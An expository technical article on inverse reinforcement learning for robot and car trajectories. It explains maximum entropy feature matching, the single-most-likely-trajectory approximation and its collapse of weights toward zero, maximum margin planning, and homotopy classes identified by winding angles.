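# Learning cost functions from demonstrated trajectories by replacing maximum entropy expectations with most likely trajectories

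## Learning a cost function by matching average features

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that use recordings of someone's behaviour to infer what that person was trying to achieve. In ordinary planning, an engineer writes a cost function, a formula that scores how undesirable each possible course of action is, and a computer searches for a course of action with a low score. In the inverse problem, the engineer has to infer the cost function from the recordings. Roboticists care about this problem because most people can walk through a crowd or drive on a motorway, but few can say how many seconds of delay they would accept to avoid a given amount of jolting. A robot with the learned cost function can also plan in places the demonstrator never visited.

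Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced one widely used version in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and used it to model the route choices of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The method, also called maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, adjusts the cost function until the predicted behaviour has the same average properties as the recorded behaviour. Taxi routes are made up of road segments from a finite set, but for continuous motion, such as a walker's path across a room, the predicted average becomes an integral that nobody can compute exactly, so engineers often use an approximation.

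### Trajectories, features and weights

Suppose a person crosses a hall with a pillar in it. She can pass the pillar on the left or on the right, where the gap is narrower. A trajectory, written x, gives her position at every moment of one crossing, and therefore also her velocity and acceleration. Two crossings along the same path at different speeds are different trajectories.

A feature is a number computed from a whole trajectory. In *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues chose features for pedestrians that suit this walker well. One is total travel time. Two others integrate her squared acceleration and squared velocity over the crossing. A fourth measures closeness to obstacles by integrating 1/d², where d is her distance from the nearest obstacle at each moment. This integral grows without limit as a path nears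 the pillar.

Each feature receives a multiplier, its weight. With the features collected in a vector f(x) and the weights in a vector θ, the cost of a trajectory is

θ·f(x) = θ₁f₁(x) + θ₂f₂(x) + … + θₙfₙ(x).

A large weight on time describes someone in a hurry who passes close to the pillar, while a large weight on closeness describes someone who keeps well away from it. The engineer picks the features by hand, and the method learns only the weights.

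### Why the recordings do not settle the weights

Suppose the walker has only two possible trajectories and closeness is the only feature, with a value of 1 on the left and 3 on the right. The recordings show her passing on the left every time. If she always takes the lowest-cost trajectory, a weight of 0.01 explains this as well as a weight of 100. A weight of zero also fits, because both trajectories then have the same cost. Ziebart and colleagues called the recovery of exact weights ill-posed for this reason, and recent work such as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) still uses the all-zero solution as the standard example.

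Real recordings also cause the opposite problem. Suppose a person passes on the left seven times in ten and on the right three times. Only a weight of zero gives both choices the lowest cost, and a weight of zero means no preference for either side.

Ziebart and colleagues built on an earlier idea of Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, which was to stop asking for the true weights and ask instead for a model whose average features equal those of the demonstrations. The averages over the N demonstrated trajectories are the empirical features,

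f̃ = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ),

and the averages under the model, with each trajectory counted by its probability, are the feature expectation E[f]. Matching the two is enough for good performance if the walker's real cost is linear in the features. Her expected cost is then θ*·E[f] for some unknown θ*, and two ways of behaving with the same average features have the same expected cost whatever θ* is. The textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, gives the version with a tolerance: if the averages differ by at most ε and the weight vector has length at most 1, the expected rewards differ by at most ε too.

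Matching the averages still leaves a choice, since many probability distributions share them. In the full hall, a given average closeness could come from a walker who always keeps the same moderate distance, or from one who alternates between brushing the pillar and staying far from it. Ziebart and colleagues use the principle of maximum entropy, taken from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, to select the most spread-out distribution that matches. Any other matching distribution would favour some trajectories over others in ways that the averages do not justify.

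### The maximum entropy distribution

In the form that Gammelli and colleagues give as the current standard, the problem is to maximise the entropy

H(p) = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx

subject to ∫ p(x) f(x) dx = f̃ and ∫ p(x) dx = 1. The usual tool for such problems is a Lagrange multiplier for each constraint. Call the multipliers of the feature constraints θ and that of the second constraint α. Setting the derivative with respect to p(x) to zero gives

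−log p(x) − 1 − α − θ·f(x) = 0,

so log p(x) is a constant minus θ·f(x). The constant has to make the probabilities integrate to one, and the result is

p(x|θ) = exp(−θ·f(x)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = ∫ exp(−θ·f(x)) dx.

The weights of the cost function are the multipliers of the matching constraints. The normalising factor Z is called the partition function. Under this distribution, trajectories of equal cost are equally probable, and each extra unit of cost divides the probability by about 2.72. Ziebart and colleagues and the textbook use rewards instead of costs, which only removes the minus sign in the exponent. The simple form assumes that the walker's choices fully determine the trajectory. Where chance affects the outcome of an action, Gammelli and colleagues multiply in the probabilities of the random transitions.

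In the two-trajectory example, the odds of going left rather than right are exp(2θ) to 1, so odds of 7 to 3 require θ = ½ log(7/3), or about 0.42. With ten times that weight, the walker would go left 99.98% of the time. The lowest-cost trajectory is the same for both weights, so we could not distinguish them by assuming a perfectly optimal walker, but we can with the maximum entropy distribution. The scale of the weights, meaning the common factor that multiplies them all, determines how random the behaviour is.

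The walker's choices may look random only because the observer cannot see everything that affects them. Economists derived the same exponential form from this idea, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses their work alongside the robotics literature. In their models, the decision-maker optimises exactly, but part of what she cares about is a shock hidden from the observer. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, her choices look to the observer like draws from an exponential formula. As the shocks shrink, the probability concentrates on the best option.

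### The gradient and its sign

The weights themselves come from maximum likelihood: one looks for the θ that makes the recordings most probable. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is

L(θ) = −θ·f̃ − log Z(θ).

The first term has the derivative −f̃. Differentiating the second term gives

−∂ log Z/∂θ = (1/Z(θ)) ∫ f(x) exp(−θ·f(x)) dx = E[f],

and therefore

∇L(θ) = E[f] − f̃,

the expected features minus the empirical ones. The gradient vanishes exactly when the features match, so maximising the likelihood and maximising the entropy under the matching constraints lead to the same weights. Learning starts from some guess and repeats the update θ ← θ + η(E[f] − f̃), where η is a small step size.

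The walker example illustrates the sign of the gradient. At θ = 0, the model predicts that she goes left and right equally often, with an average closeness of 2. Her recordings, with seven crossings on the left and three on the right, average 1.6. The model overpredicts closeness by 0.4, so the gradient is positive and the weight on closeness rises. This raises the cost of the narrow gap, and the model predicts it less often. The weight stops rising at θ ≈ 0.42, where the predicted average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6. In general, a feature's weight rises when the model overpredicts the feature and falls when the model underpredicts it. Papers that use rewards instead of costs have the opposite gradient, f̃ − E[f], which often causes confusion when comparing papers.

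Gradient ascent on the log-likelihood L cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one, because the negative log-likelihood is convex whenever the reward is linear in the weights, as Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026) note in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The matrix of second derivatives of L is minus the covariance matrix of the features, so L can be flat in some directions but can never curve upwards. For example, if two features always rise and fall together, L is flat in one direction, and the data cannot determine how to divide the weight between them. The guarantee for gradient ascent also assumes that E[f] is correct at every step.

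### Splines and their free parameters

A continuous trajectory specifies a position at infinitely many moments, but a computer can only work with a finite list of numbers. Trajectories are therefore usually represented as splines, which are chains of polynomial pieces that join smoothly at a few control points. Kuderer's dissertation, *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation* (2015), covers both pedestrians and cars and uses two kinds of spline.

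For pedestrians, the spline pieces are cubic. Each control point has four parameters, two for position and two for velocity in the plane, and the total travel time is one more parameter. A spline with m segments has m + 1 control points and thus 4(m + 1) + 1 parameters.

For cars, Kuderer switches to quintic splines, whose pieces are polynomials of degree five. In a cubic spline, the acceleration can jump where two pieces meet. The curvature of the path can then jump too, which would require the steering wheel to turn instantaneously. A quintic polynomial in one coordinate has six coefficients, just enough to fit the position, velocity and acceleration at both ends. Neighbouring segments share these values at their common control point, so the acceleration is continuous throughout the trajectory.

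Each control point of a quintic spline in the plane therefore holds six numbers, three for each coordinate. If the walker's crossing has five segments, it has six control points, and her current position, velocity and acceleration fix the first. With the total time also fixed, the other five control points determine the crossing, which leaves 5 × 6 = 30 free numbers. Counting coefficients gives the same total, because the five segments have 60, continuity at the four inner joints removes 24, and the starting state removes 6.

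Velocity and acceleration are also polynomials in this representation, so the integrals of their squares have closed formulas. The representation also reduces the maximum entropy model's integral over all trajectories to an integral over 30 ordinary variables.

### From a sum over a grid to an integral over splines

The feature expectation takes little computation on a small grid of states. In a recent example, Rusu and colleagues used recordings of visitors walking through a ceramics gallery in Los Angeles, divided the floor into cells 0.3 m wide, and allowed five actions: stay, up, down, left and right. Fifty steps permit about 10³⁵ different action sequences, far too many to list. The algorithm of Ziebart and colleagues can avoid listing them because the cost of a path is the sum of the costs of its cells. It works backwards from the end and computes, for each cell, the sum of exp(−cost)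 over all continuations. Ratios of these sums give the probability of each action in each cell. A forward pass then starts from the walker's initial position and uses these probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each cell. Multiplying each cell's expected visits by its features and summing over all cells gives E[f].

According to Shah and colleagues, the work for one such computation is proportional to the number of states times actions times steps. With 1,000 cells, 5 actions and 50 steps, that is 250,000 elementary operations. The computation was feasible in 2008 even for the Pittsburgh road network, which had over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 transitions between them, although Ziebart and colleagues sped up the taxi experiment by considering only a fixed class of reasonably good paths.

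The grid achieves this by discarding much of what the walking features measure. A walker with five actions crosses a room diagonally in a staircase pattern, and her acceleration can't be computed from her position alone. Adding velocity to the state, with ten levels for each of its two components, multiplies the number of states by 100, so a hall of 10 by 10 metres has about 110,000 states. Modelling two pedestrians jointly squares this number, to roughly 12 billion. Kretzschmar and colleagues rejected discretisation for these reasons. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the same problem in economics, where the classical estimators become infeasible once the state space is large or contains continuous variables.

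With splines the features keep their meaning, but the sum becomes

E[f] = ∫ f(x) p(x|θ) dx,

taken over all 30 free parameters. Evaluating it on a lattice with ten values per parameter would take 10³⁰ trajectories. The backward recursion does not rescue the computation, even though the cost of a spline is also a sum over its segments. Where the grid version stores one number per cell, the spline version has to store a function of six continuous variables at each control point. Ten values per variable make a million entries, and each segment links every entry at one end with every entry at the other, a million million pairs.

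The difficulty comes from the pillar as well as the number of dimensions. If the cost contained only squared velocities and accelerations over a fixed time, it would be quadratic in the spline parameters, the distribution would be Gaussian, and E[f] would follow from standard matrix formulas in any number of dimensions. But the pillar makes trajectories close to it very improbable, which splits the distribution into one peak for crossings on the left and another for crossings on the right. Kretzschmar and colleagues also found that the peaks are narrow, so a randomly chosen spline almost never resembles a plausible walk. Some sampling methods concentrate on the peaks, but Kuderer judged the one in the dissertation to require a great deal of computation.

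The empirical features f̃ stay the same throughout learning, but E[f] depends on the weights, so it must be recomputed after every update. Each demonstration also needs its own expectation because it has its own starting state and surroundings. With twenty demonstrations and thirty updates, learning requires 600 of these integrals.

The shortcut is to replace the average by a peak. In the simplest version, which Kuderer applied to driving, the features of the single most probable trajectory stand in for the feature expectation:

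E[f] ≈ f(x*), where x* minimises θ·f(x).

An optimiser can find x* by starting from a rough guess and repeatedly lowering the cost, without evaluating Z. A trajectory of locally highest probability is a mode of the distribution, and the mode approximation replaces the feature expectation with the features of one or more modes. Since the walker has one mode on each side of the pillar, a second version optimises one trajectory for each way around the obstacles and averages their features, weighted by the probability of each way. Both versions update the weights by comparing the recordings with one or a few of the model's most likely trajectories instead of the average over all trajectories.

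## Replacing the average with one optimised trajectory

Kuderer developed the single-trajectory version with Shilpa Gulati and Wolfram Burgard to teach a car to drive on a motorway in the style of a particular driver. It substitutes f(x*), the features of the lowest-cost trajectory, for E[f] in the gradient and leaves the rest of maximum entropy learning unchanged. This replaces an integral over all trajectories with the kind of planning problem a robot has to solve anyway. But the change also alters the function that learning maximises, and the new function's maximum is at an awkward point.

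### The algorithm

Write xᵢ for the i-th demonstration and xᵢ* for the lowest-cost trajectory in the same situation. The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Compute the empirical features f̃ from the recordings.
2. Choose initial weights. Kuderer allows arbitrary values.
3. For each demonstration, copy the recorded position, velocity and acceleration into the first control point of a spline and hold them fixed.
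4. Vary the remaining control points until the cost θ·f(x) stops falling. The result is xᵢ*.
5. Average the features of the optimised trajectories and subtract f̃.
6. Add η times this difference to the weights, and go back to step 3 until the weights settle.

On the motorway, an extra first step predicts how the other cars will move. Their predicted trajectories stay fixed while the optimiser varies the trajectory of the learner's car.

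Instead of 600 integrals, twenty demonstrations and thirty updates would require 600 searches, each for one good point in a space of 30 variables.

### Finding the lowest-cost trajectory

Step 4 needs the gradient of the cost with respect to the spline parameters. (The gradient in step 6 is a different one, taken with respect to the weights.) Since the cost is a weighted sum, its gradient is the same weighted sum of the feature gradients, Σ θⱼ∇fⱼ(x). For squared acceleration the gradient has a closed formula, like the feature itself. Closeness to obstacles has no such formula, so Kuderer samples the trajectory at times t₁, t₂, … and approximates the integral by

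f(x) ≈ Σ ½(tₖ₊₁ − tₖ)(c(x, tₖ) + c(x, tₖ₊₁)),

where c is the quantity under the integral, here 1/d². Replacing c by its gradient gives the gradient of the feature, and at each sampling time the gradient of c does have an exact formula.

These gradients vary widely in size. The slope of 1/d² has magnitude 2/d³, which is 2 at one metre from the pillar and 128 at a quarter of a metre. A step size that suits the open hall would move a path near the pillar to the other side of it. The spline parameters also have different units (metres, metres per second and metres per second squared), so no single step size suits them all.

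Kuderer therefore uses RPROP, an optimiser that Riedmiller and Braun proposed in *A Direct Adaptive Method for Faster Backpropagation Learning* for training neural networks. RPROP keeps a separate step size for every parameter and uses only the sign of the derivative, ignoring its magnitude. The step grows if the sign is the same as in the previous round and shrinks if the sign has flipped, which means the parameter has jumped over a minimum. A control point close to the pillar then doesn't move further than the others just because its derivative is 64 times larger.

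### The function that the updates climb

With exact expectations, the updates climb the log-likelihood L. After the substitution they climb a different function. For a single situation it is

G(θ) = minₓ θ·f(x) − θ·f̃,

and with several demonstrations G is the average of such terms, each with its own minimum over the trajectories available in that situation. Each term subtracts what the walker's crossing cost from what the cheapest possible crossing would have cost. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, in *Learning to Search*, use the same gap, with the opposite sign, to measure how far an example path is from optimal.

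The update is the gradient of G. Changing the weights by a small amount Δ changes the cost of the old x* by Δ·f(x*). The minimiser also shifts slightly, but this has no first-order effect on the cost because x* minimises it. The gradient of the minimum cost is therefore f(x*), a result called the envelope theorem. Subtracting f̃ gives f(x*) − f̃, the difference that step 5 computes. The update doesn't require computing how the optimal trajectory moves when the weights change, which would take second derivatives of the cost.

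G is concave, like L, because the cost θ·f(x) of a fixed trajectory is linear in θ, and the minimum of any collection of linear functions is concave. G has a kink where two trajectories tie for the lowest cost, such as one on each side of the pillar. At a kink, the features of either trajectory give a valid update direction.

G is also never positive, provided a spline can reproduce the recording. The demonstration is then one of the trajectories over which the minimum is taken, so the minimum can't exceed the demonstration's cost. G also scales in proportion to the weights. Multiplying θ by any positive c multiplies the cost of every trajectory by c and leaves x* unchanged, so G(cθ) = cG(θ).

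### Why the maximum lies at zero

Because of the proportionality, G either stays at zero or falls linearly as θ moves away from 0 in a fixed direction. It stays at zero only if every demonstration is optimal under weights in that direction.

If such a direction exists, all weight vectors along it are equally good. The algorithm can then recover the ratios between the weights but not their scale, so it learns nothing about how random the walker's behaviour is. If no such direction exists, G is negative everywhere except at the origin, so the best weights are all zero, which is the solution maximum entropy learning was supposed to get rid of.

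Real recordings nearly always lead to zero. Ratliff and colleagues observe that on real problems there is almost never an optimal plan with the demonstrated features, because the engineer's model simplifies the world the demonstrator acts in, and the demonstrator would rarely be optimal even in that model. Kuderer likewise found that no linear combination of the chosen features makes the motorway recordings exactly optimal.

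Exact feature matching is impossible in this case too. Multiplying the feature difference by the weights gives

θ·(f(x*) − f̃) = G(θ).

If the features matched, the left side would be zero, and every demonstration would have to be optimal. As long as G is negative, the same equation implies that each update points partly back towards the origin.

The weight collapses in the example of the walker with only two possible crossings. Her closeness is 1 on the left and 3 on the right, and her average is 1.6. For any positive weight, the lowest-cost crossing is on the left, so the feature difference is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and every update lowers the weight by the same amount, however small it already is. Starting from 1 with η = 0.1, the weight drops below zero at the seventeenth update. For a negative weight, the lowest-cost crossing is on the right, so the difference is 3 − 1.6 = 1.4 and the next update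 raises the weight to 0.12. From then on it hovers around zero, whereas the exact method stopped at 0.42.

What went missing can be written down. Factor the cost of the best trajectory out of the partition function:

Z(θ) = exp(−θ·f(x*)) · V(θ), with V(θ) = ∫ exp(−(θ·f(x) − θ·f(x*))) dx.

The exponent inside V contains the excess cost of each trajectory over the best one, so V is large when many trajectories are nearly as good as x*. Substituting into the log-likelihood gives

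L(θ) = G(θ) − log V(θ).

Scaling up the weights increases every excess cost and shrinks V, so −log V rises. This raises the likelihood by concentrating probability near the best trajectory, but the higher excess cost of imperfect demonstrations lowers it through G. The balance between these two effects fixes the scale of the weights. The mode approximation drops V, which is the only term that pushes the weights away from zero.

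### Fixing the scale by hand

A practical version of the algorithm needs an additional rule to keep the weights away from the origin. The choice of rule affects both the scale of the weights and the ratios between them, and changing the ratios changes the trajectories that the robot will plan.

Suppose the hall is 10 metres long and the walker crosses it in a straight line at a steady speed. Her features are the travel time T and the integrated squared velocity, which is 100/T. With weights a and b, the cheapest crossing takes T = 10√(b/a) seconds. In one recording she hurries and takes 5 seconds, with features 5 and 20. In the other she dawdles and takes 20 seconds, with features 20 and 5. Both averages are 12.5, and

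G = 20√(ab) − 12.5(a + b),

which is negative for all positive weights. Three ways of fixing the scale now give three different walkers:

| Rule | Learned weights (a, b) | Predicted crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the weight on time at 1 | 1, 0.64 | 8 s |
| Fix the weight on squared velocity at 1 | 0.64, 1 | 12.5 s |
| Make the weights sum to 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 10 s |

Fixing the weight on time removes that feature from the matching. The updates can then match the squared velocity exactly, since 100/8 = 12.5, and all of the error is in the travel time. If the weight on squared velocity is fixed instead, the updates can match the travel time exactly, and all of the error is in the squared velocity.

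The effect of making the weights sum to 1 depends on the units, although the constraint looks more even-handed. If the engineer measures time in minutes, the predicted crossing drops from 10 seconds to about 8. Ratliff and colleagues describe a related problem in their own method, where a feature with ten times the range of another tends to dominate when the length of the weight vector is limited. Yang, Zhang and Liu (2021), in *A hierarchical behavior prediction framework at signalized intersections*, use the single-trajectory approximation for cars approaching a yellow light and rescale all features to the same magnitude before learning. This removes the dependence on units, though the rescaling is itself a choice.

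Normalisation can also lead to weights that are nonzero but useless. Suppose one feature counts the seconds spent within 20 centimetres of the pillar, and the walker never goes that close. If all the weight is on this feature, every recording has zero cost, no trajectory can have a lower cost, and G reaches its maximum of zero. These weights therefore score higher on G than any sensible compromise between time and effort. The motorway model has a feature of this kind, a penalty for following another car too closely, which is zero as long as the driver keeps the desired distance.

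Most applications need positive weights for a separate reason. A negative weight on squared acceleration would reward violent movement and leave the cost without a minimum. Yang and colleagues guarantee positivity by writing each weight as θⱼ = exp(uⱼ) and updating uⱼ. The weights then cannot reach zero, but they can still drift towards it. Each update changes the sum of the uⱼ by the step size times G(θ), which is negative while any demonstration is suboptimal, so the product of the weights keeps shrinking. Strictly positive lower bounds stop the drift. However, shrinking all the weights together always increases a negative G, so at least one weight ends up at its bound and acts as if the engineer had fixed it in advance.

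The remaining option is to stop early. Yang and colleagues end the learning when the feature difference falls below a threshold. The difference depends only on the ratios of the weights, so shrinking them all together does not reduce it. If no weights make every demonstration optimal, the difference also has a positive minimum, and a threshold below that minimum never ends the learning. Stopping after a set number of updates always ends it, but the result then depends on the initial weights and the step size. In the two-crossing example, the weight is 0.7 after five updates and 0.4 after ten, and the second value is close to the correct 0.42 only by luck.

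A planner can still work despite these problems, because the lowest-cost trajectory depends only on the ratios of the weights. Yang and colleagues predicted the cars' positions with an average error of 0.85 metres, helped by a further parameter that they adjusted to each driver while the car approached. The missing scale matters when someone wants to calculate probabilities from the weights, such as how likely a pedestrian is to take the second-best path.

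### From random samples to cost minimisers

The maximum entropy model treats each demonstration as a random draw. Kuderer acknowledges that, after the substitution, the method no longer does this and instead assumes that the demonstrator minimises a cost function. The method then belongs to inverse optimal control, an older field that *Learning to Search* traces to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on linear systems.

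Suppose the walker sways slightly as she crosses. In the random-sample model, some sway is expected, and its size indicates the scale of the weights. If she is instead assumed to minimise cost, the features have to explain the sway. When none of them does, the algorithm can only reduce the discrepancy by distorting the weights, for example by giving acceleration a lower weight than it has for her.

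Kuderer considered the approximation suitable for motorway driving. For pedestrians, Kuderer concluded that it "does not handle non-optimal demonstrations well" and used sampling instead in the dissertation. These judgements are consistent if drivers who keep to a lane at a steady speed stay closer to their own optimum than people who walk around each other in a room. This seems plausible, but Kuderer did not measure it in the dissertation.

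### The structured perceptron and maximum margin planning

Researchers had already arrived at the same update without starting from an integral they could not compute. Collins used it in *Discriminative Training Methods for Hidden Markov Models* to label the words of a sentence as nouns, verbs and so on. The method, usually called the structured perceptron, finds the best-scoring sequence of labels under the current weights. If that sequence is wrong, it adds the features of the correct sequence to the weights and subtracts those of the predicted sequence. For example, if it labels "saw" as a noun in "the man saw the dog", the weights for "saw" as a verb go up by one and those for "saw" as a noun go down by one. With costs in place of scores, the signs flip and the rule becomes θ ← θ + f(x*) − f(xᵢ), which is the single-trajectory update for one demonstration with η = 1.

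Collins offered the structured perceptron as an alternative to maximum entropy models and reduced the error rate by 11.9% relative to a maximum entropy tagger. This is encouraging for mode approximations, but that tagger normalised its probabilities word by word rather than over whole sentences, so the experiment did not compare a mode with the corresponding full average.

The perceptron also starts from zero weights, which give all label sequences the same score. The program picks one, and if it is wrong, the update moves the weights away from zero. Collins proved that if some weight vector of length 1 scores every correct sequence above every incorrect one by a margin of at least δ, the program makes at most R²/δ² mistakes, where R bounds the length of the feature differences. Once the program stops making mistakes, the weights stay at their current values.

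This guarantee does not hold for trajectories. A sentence has finitely many labellings, so the correct one can score higher than the rest by a positive margin. A recorded crossing has neighbours that differ from it by a millimetre and have almost the same cost, so no positive margin exists. Collins also gives a bound for data without a positive margin, but for a continuous set of trajectories it allows at least one mistake per demonstration, which is no restriction. In practice the optimised trajectory never coincides with the recording, and the updates never stop on their own.

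Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, dealt with the zero solution directly. Their aim was to make a planner imitate example paths across a map, and they did not need to assume that the person who drew the paths was minimising any cost. They introduce a loss l(x), which is zero for the demonstration and grows as x departs from it. For a path on a grid, the loss can be the number of cells that the planner visits and the teacher did not. In terms of costs, the method asks for weights with

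θ·f(xᵢ) ≤ θ·f(x) − l(x) for every alternative x,

so a very different path has to be much more expensive than the demonstration, while a similar one may cost nearly the same. Since no weights may achieve this for all demonstrations, learning minimises the average violation

θ·f(xᵢ) − minₓ [θ·f(x) − l(x)]

plus a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² on the size of the weights. Without the loss and the penalty, this objective is −G. The update is also the same, except that the optimiser looks for a trajectory that is both cheap and different from the demonstration, and that the penalty pulls the weights back a little each time.

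At θ = 0 all costs are equal, so the violation equals the largest loss that any trajectory can have. Zero weights are now a bad solution, provided that the demonstrations agree enough for some other weights to do better. The penalty is needed to keep the weights from growing too large. As Ratliff and colleagues point out in the later work, if the demonstration has even a slightly lower cost than the alternatives, scaling up the weights can make the gap arbitrarily large, so the margin would be meaningless without the penalty.

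For the walker with two crossings, let the loss be 1 for choosing the other side, and ignore the penalty. With seven demonstrations on the left and three on the right, the average violation is

0.7 · max(0, 1 − 2θ) + 0.3 · max(0, 1 + 2θ).

The margin objective is 1 at θ = 0 and falls to its minimum of 0.6 at θ = 0.5. This happens to be near the maximum entropy answer of 0.42. If nine demonstrations out of ten went left, however, the margin method would still give 0.5, while maximum entropy would give 1.10. Setting the loss to 10 instead of 1 would give θ = 5. The margin does fix the scale of θ, but that scale comes from the engineer's loss function and does not reflect how consistently the walker chooses the left.

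### When the optimiser finds only a local minimum

So far x* has meant the trajectory of lowest cost. On a grid, a search algorithm such as A* can find it, and Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich used A* in their experiments. A spline optimiser only moves downhill from its initial guess. If the guess passes the pillar on the right, the optimiser will usually stay on the right, because the cost rises steeply between the two sides.

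Suppose the walker went left, with a closeness of 1, and the optimiser starts on the right and stays there, with a closeness of 3. The model seems to overpredict closeness by 2, so the weight rises. A higher weight increases the left side's cost advantage, but the optimiser stays on the right, so the same difference appears in the next round and the weight grows without limit. This failure is the opposite of the collapse to zero. It is easy to detect because the supposedly optimal trajectory has a higher cost than the recorded one, which is impossible for a true minimum.

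Starting the optimiser at the demonstration prevents this. If the search never ends at a higher cost than it began with, the optimised trajectory costs no more than the recording, and the two normally pass the pillar on the same side. In Kuderer's description of step 4, the program optimises the demonstrated trajectories themselves. On the motorway, Kuderer also sets the target lane to the one nearest the end of the recording, so that the program does not compare a lane change with a drive straight ahead. A large step can still move a path to the other side of a pedestrian or obstacle, so Kuderer's planner discards any step that changes sides and tries a smaller one.

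If the optimiser always finds the best trajectory on the demonstrated side, everything said about G still holds, with the minimum taken over that side only. G is still concave, never positive and proportional to the weights. If the optimiser switches sides between rounds, the updates no longer follow the gradient of any single function, so concavity no longer provides any guarantee.

Restricting the search to one side means that the algorithm learns only how the walker moves once she has chosen a side, and nothing from the choice itself. In the example with only two crossings, each side contains a single trajectory, so the optimised crossing is always identical to the recorded one. The feature difference is then zero for every weight, so her seven-to-three preference for the left has no effect on learning.

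Starting the search at the demonstration also makes it hard to notice when the optimiser hasn't finished. If it stops after a few steps, the trajectory and its features are still close to those of the demonstration, whatever the weights. The small difference in features makes the learning appear to have converged when it has barely begun. An engineer can test for this by restarting the search from a deliberately poor guess that passes obstacles on the same side and checking whether it reaches the same cost.

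## Finding and identifying the different ways around obstacles

To learn from which side of an obstacle the walker chose, a program has to optimise a trajectory for each way through the hall, not only for the demonstrated one. It therefore needs a list of these ways and a test of whether two trajectories take the same one.

### Why descent reaches only one minimum

The closeness feature separates paths on the left of the pillar from paths on the right. Suppose the pillar is a thin pole and the walker passes it in a long straight line at one metre per second. The integral of 1/d² is then π divided by the passing distance in metres, so it is 3.1 at one metre, 31 at ten centimetres and 314 at one centimetre. Moving her path gradually from the left side to the right means passing it through the pole, where the cost is infinite. The cost therefore has a separate minimum on each side, and small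 downhill steps never lead from one to the other.

Other people create the same kind of barrier. Kuderer's model of pedestrians has a second closeness feature, the integral of 1/d², where d is the distance between two people at the same moment. Their paths can cross safely if they reach the crossing point at different times. De Groot, Ferranti and colleagues (2024), in *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments*, therefore add time as a third axis, so that a moving pedestrian becomes a slanted tube. A robot's trajectory can go around either side of the tube, which includes passing in front of the pedestrian or behind him.

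### Homotopy classes

Two paths with the same endpoints are homotopic if a continuous deformation turns one into the other without touching an obstacle. Write p₁(t) and p₂(t) for the paths, with t running from 0 at the start s to 1 at the end e. The deformation is a continuous function H(t, γ) that never enters an obstacle and satisfies

H(t, 0) = p₁(t), H(t, 1) = p₂(t), H(0, γ) = s, H(1, γ) = e.

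As γ goes from 0 to 1, the first path deforms continuously into the second while both endpoints stay fixed. If one endpoint were free, we could pull the path back past the pillar and lay it down on the other side.

A homotopy class contains all the trajectories that are homotopic to one another. In the hall, crossings that pass the pillar on the left form one class, and those that pass it on the right form another. There are infinitely many more classes, since the walker could also circle the pillar any number of times, but people in a hurry don't do this. The number of direct ways through depends on the layout. Three pillars side by side across the hall give her four ways through, while three in a row, one behind another, give her 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

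When several people interact, the definition applies to the composite trajectory, which combines all their trajectories. Two composite trajectories are homotopic if a continuous deformation turns one into the other without anyone touching an obstacle or another person.

Suppose the pillar is gone and the walker, going east, meets a man going west along the same line. They can both step to their right or both step to their left. With no obstacle in the hall, either path alone could slide freely from one side to the other. But sliding both paths from one arrangement to the other would make the two people collide, so the two classes exist only for the composite trajectory.

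### Winding angles

To decide which class a trajectory belongs to, a program can follow the line from the obstacle to the walker and add up the angles through which it turns, with anticlockwise turns positive. The total is the winding angle. Put the pillar at the origin and let the walker cross from 5 metres west of it to 5 metres east of it. Four moments are enough to work out the angle:

| Moment | Passing left | Direction from pillar | Passing right | Direction from pillar |
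|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (−5, 0) | 180° | (−5, 0) | 180° |
| Before the pillar | (−1, 1) | 135° | (−1, −1) | 225° |
| After the pillar | (1, 1) | 45° | (1, −1) | 315° |
| End | (5, 0) | 0° | (5, 0) | 360° |

The line turns by −45°, −90° and −45° on the left, a total of −180°, and by +180° on the right. The final directions, 0° and 360°, are the same, so the side can't be determined from the start and end directions alone. The steps must be short enough that the line turns by less than 180° from one step to the next. Kuderer's program shortens its steps when the line turns quickly and lengthens them when it turns slowly.

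The angle differs from 180° when the pillar is off the straight line between her endpoints. If the pillar stands a metre to the left of that line, passing it on the right gives about +157° and passing it on the left gives about −203°, which still differ by 360°. For fixed endpoints, the winding angles of any two trajectories around the same obstacle differ by a whole number of full turns, so small numerical errors cannot put a trajectory in the wrong class.

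For two people, the program follows the line from one person to the other while both move. In the example of the walker and the man, the line from him to her points west at the start and east at the end. If both keep right, she is south of him when they meet, and the line turns by +180°. If both keep left, it turns by −180°. The sign convention varies between papers. *Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Topological Invariance for Navigation at Uncontrolled Intersections* (Roh, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2020) counts clockwise turns as positive.

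With several obstacles and people, each obstacle–person pair and each pair of people has its own winding angle. The list of these angles is the label of the class.

### What winding angles cannot distinguish

Two paths with equal winding angles are homologous, which is a weaker relation than being in the same homotopy class. Roughly, two paths are homologous if together they form the complete boundary of a surface that contains no obstacle. Bhattacharya, Likhachev and Kumar note in *Topological Constraints in Search-based Robot Path Planning* that homologous paths can belong to different homotopy classes, although homotopic paths are always homologous.

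The difference lies in the order of the turns. Suppose the walker circles one pillar anticlockwise, then a second pillar anticlockwise, then the first clockwise and the second clockwise. The turns around each pillar cancel, so both winding angles are the same as if she had circled neither. But a thread she trailed behind her would be caught on the pillars, and sliding could not free it while both its ends stayed fixed. Kuderer gives an example of two paths around two obstacles. Both paths have winding angles of +180° and −180°, but neither can slide onto the other.

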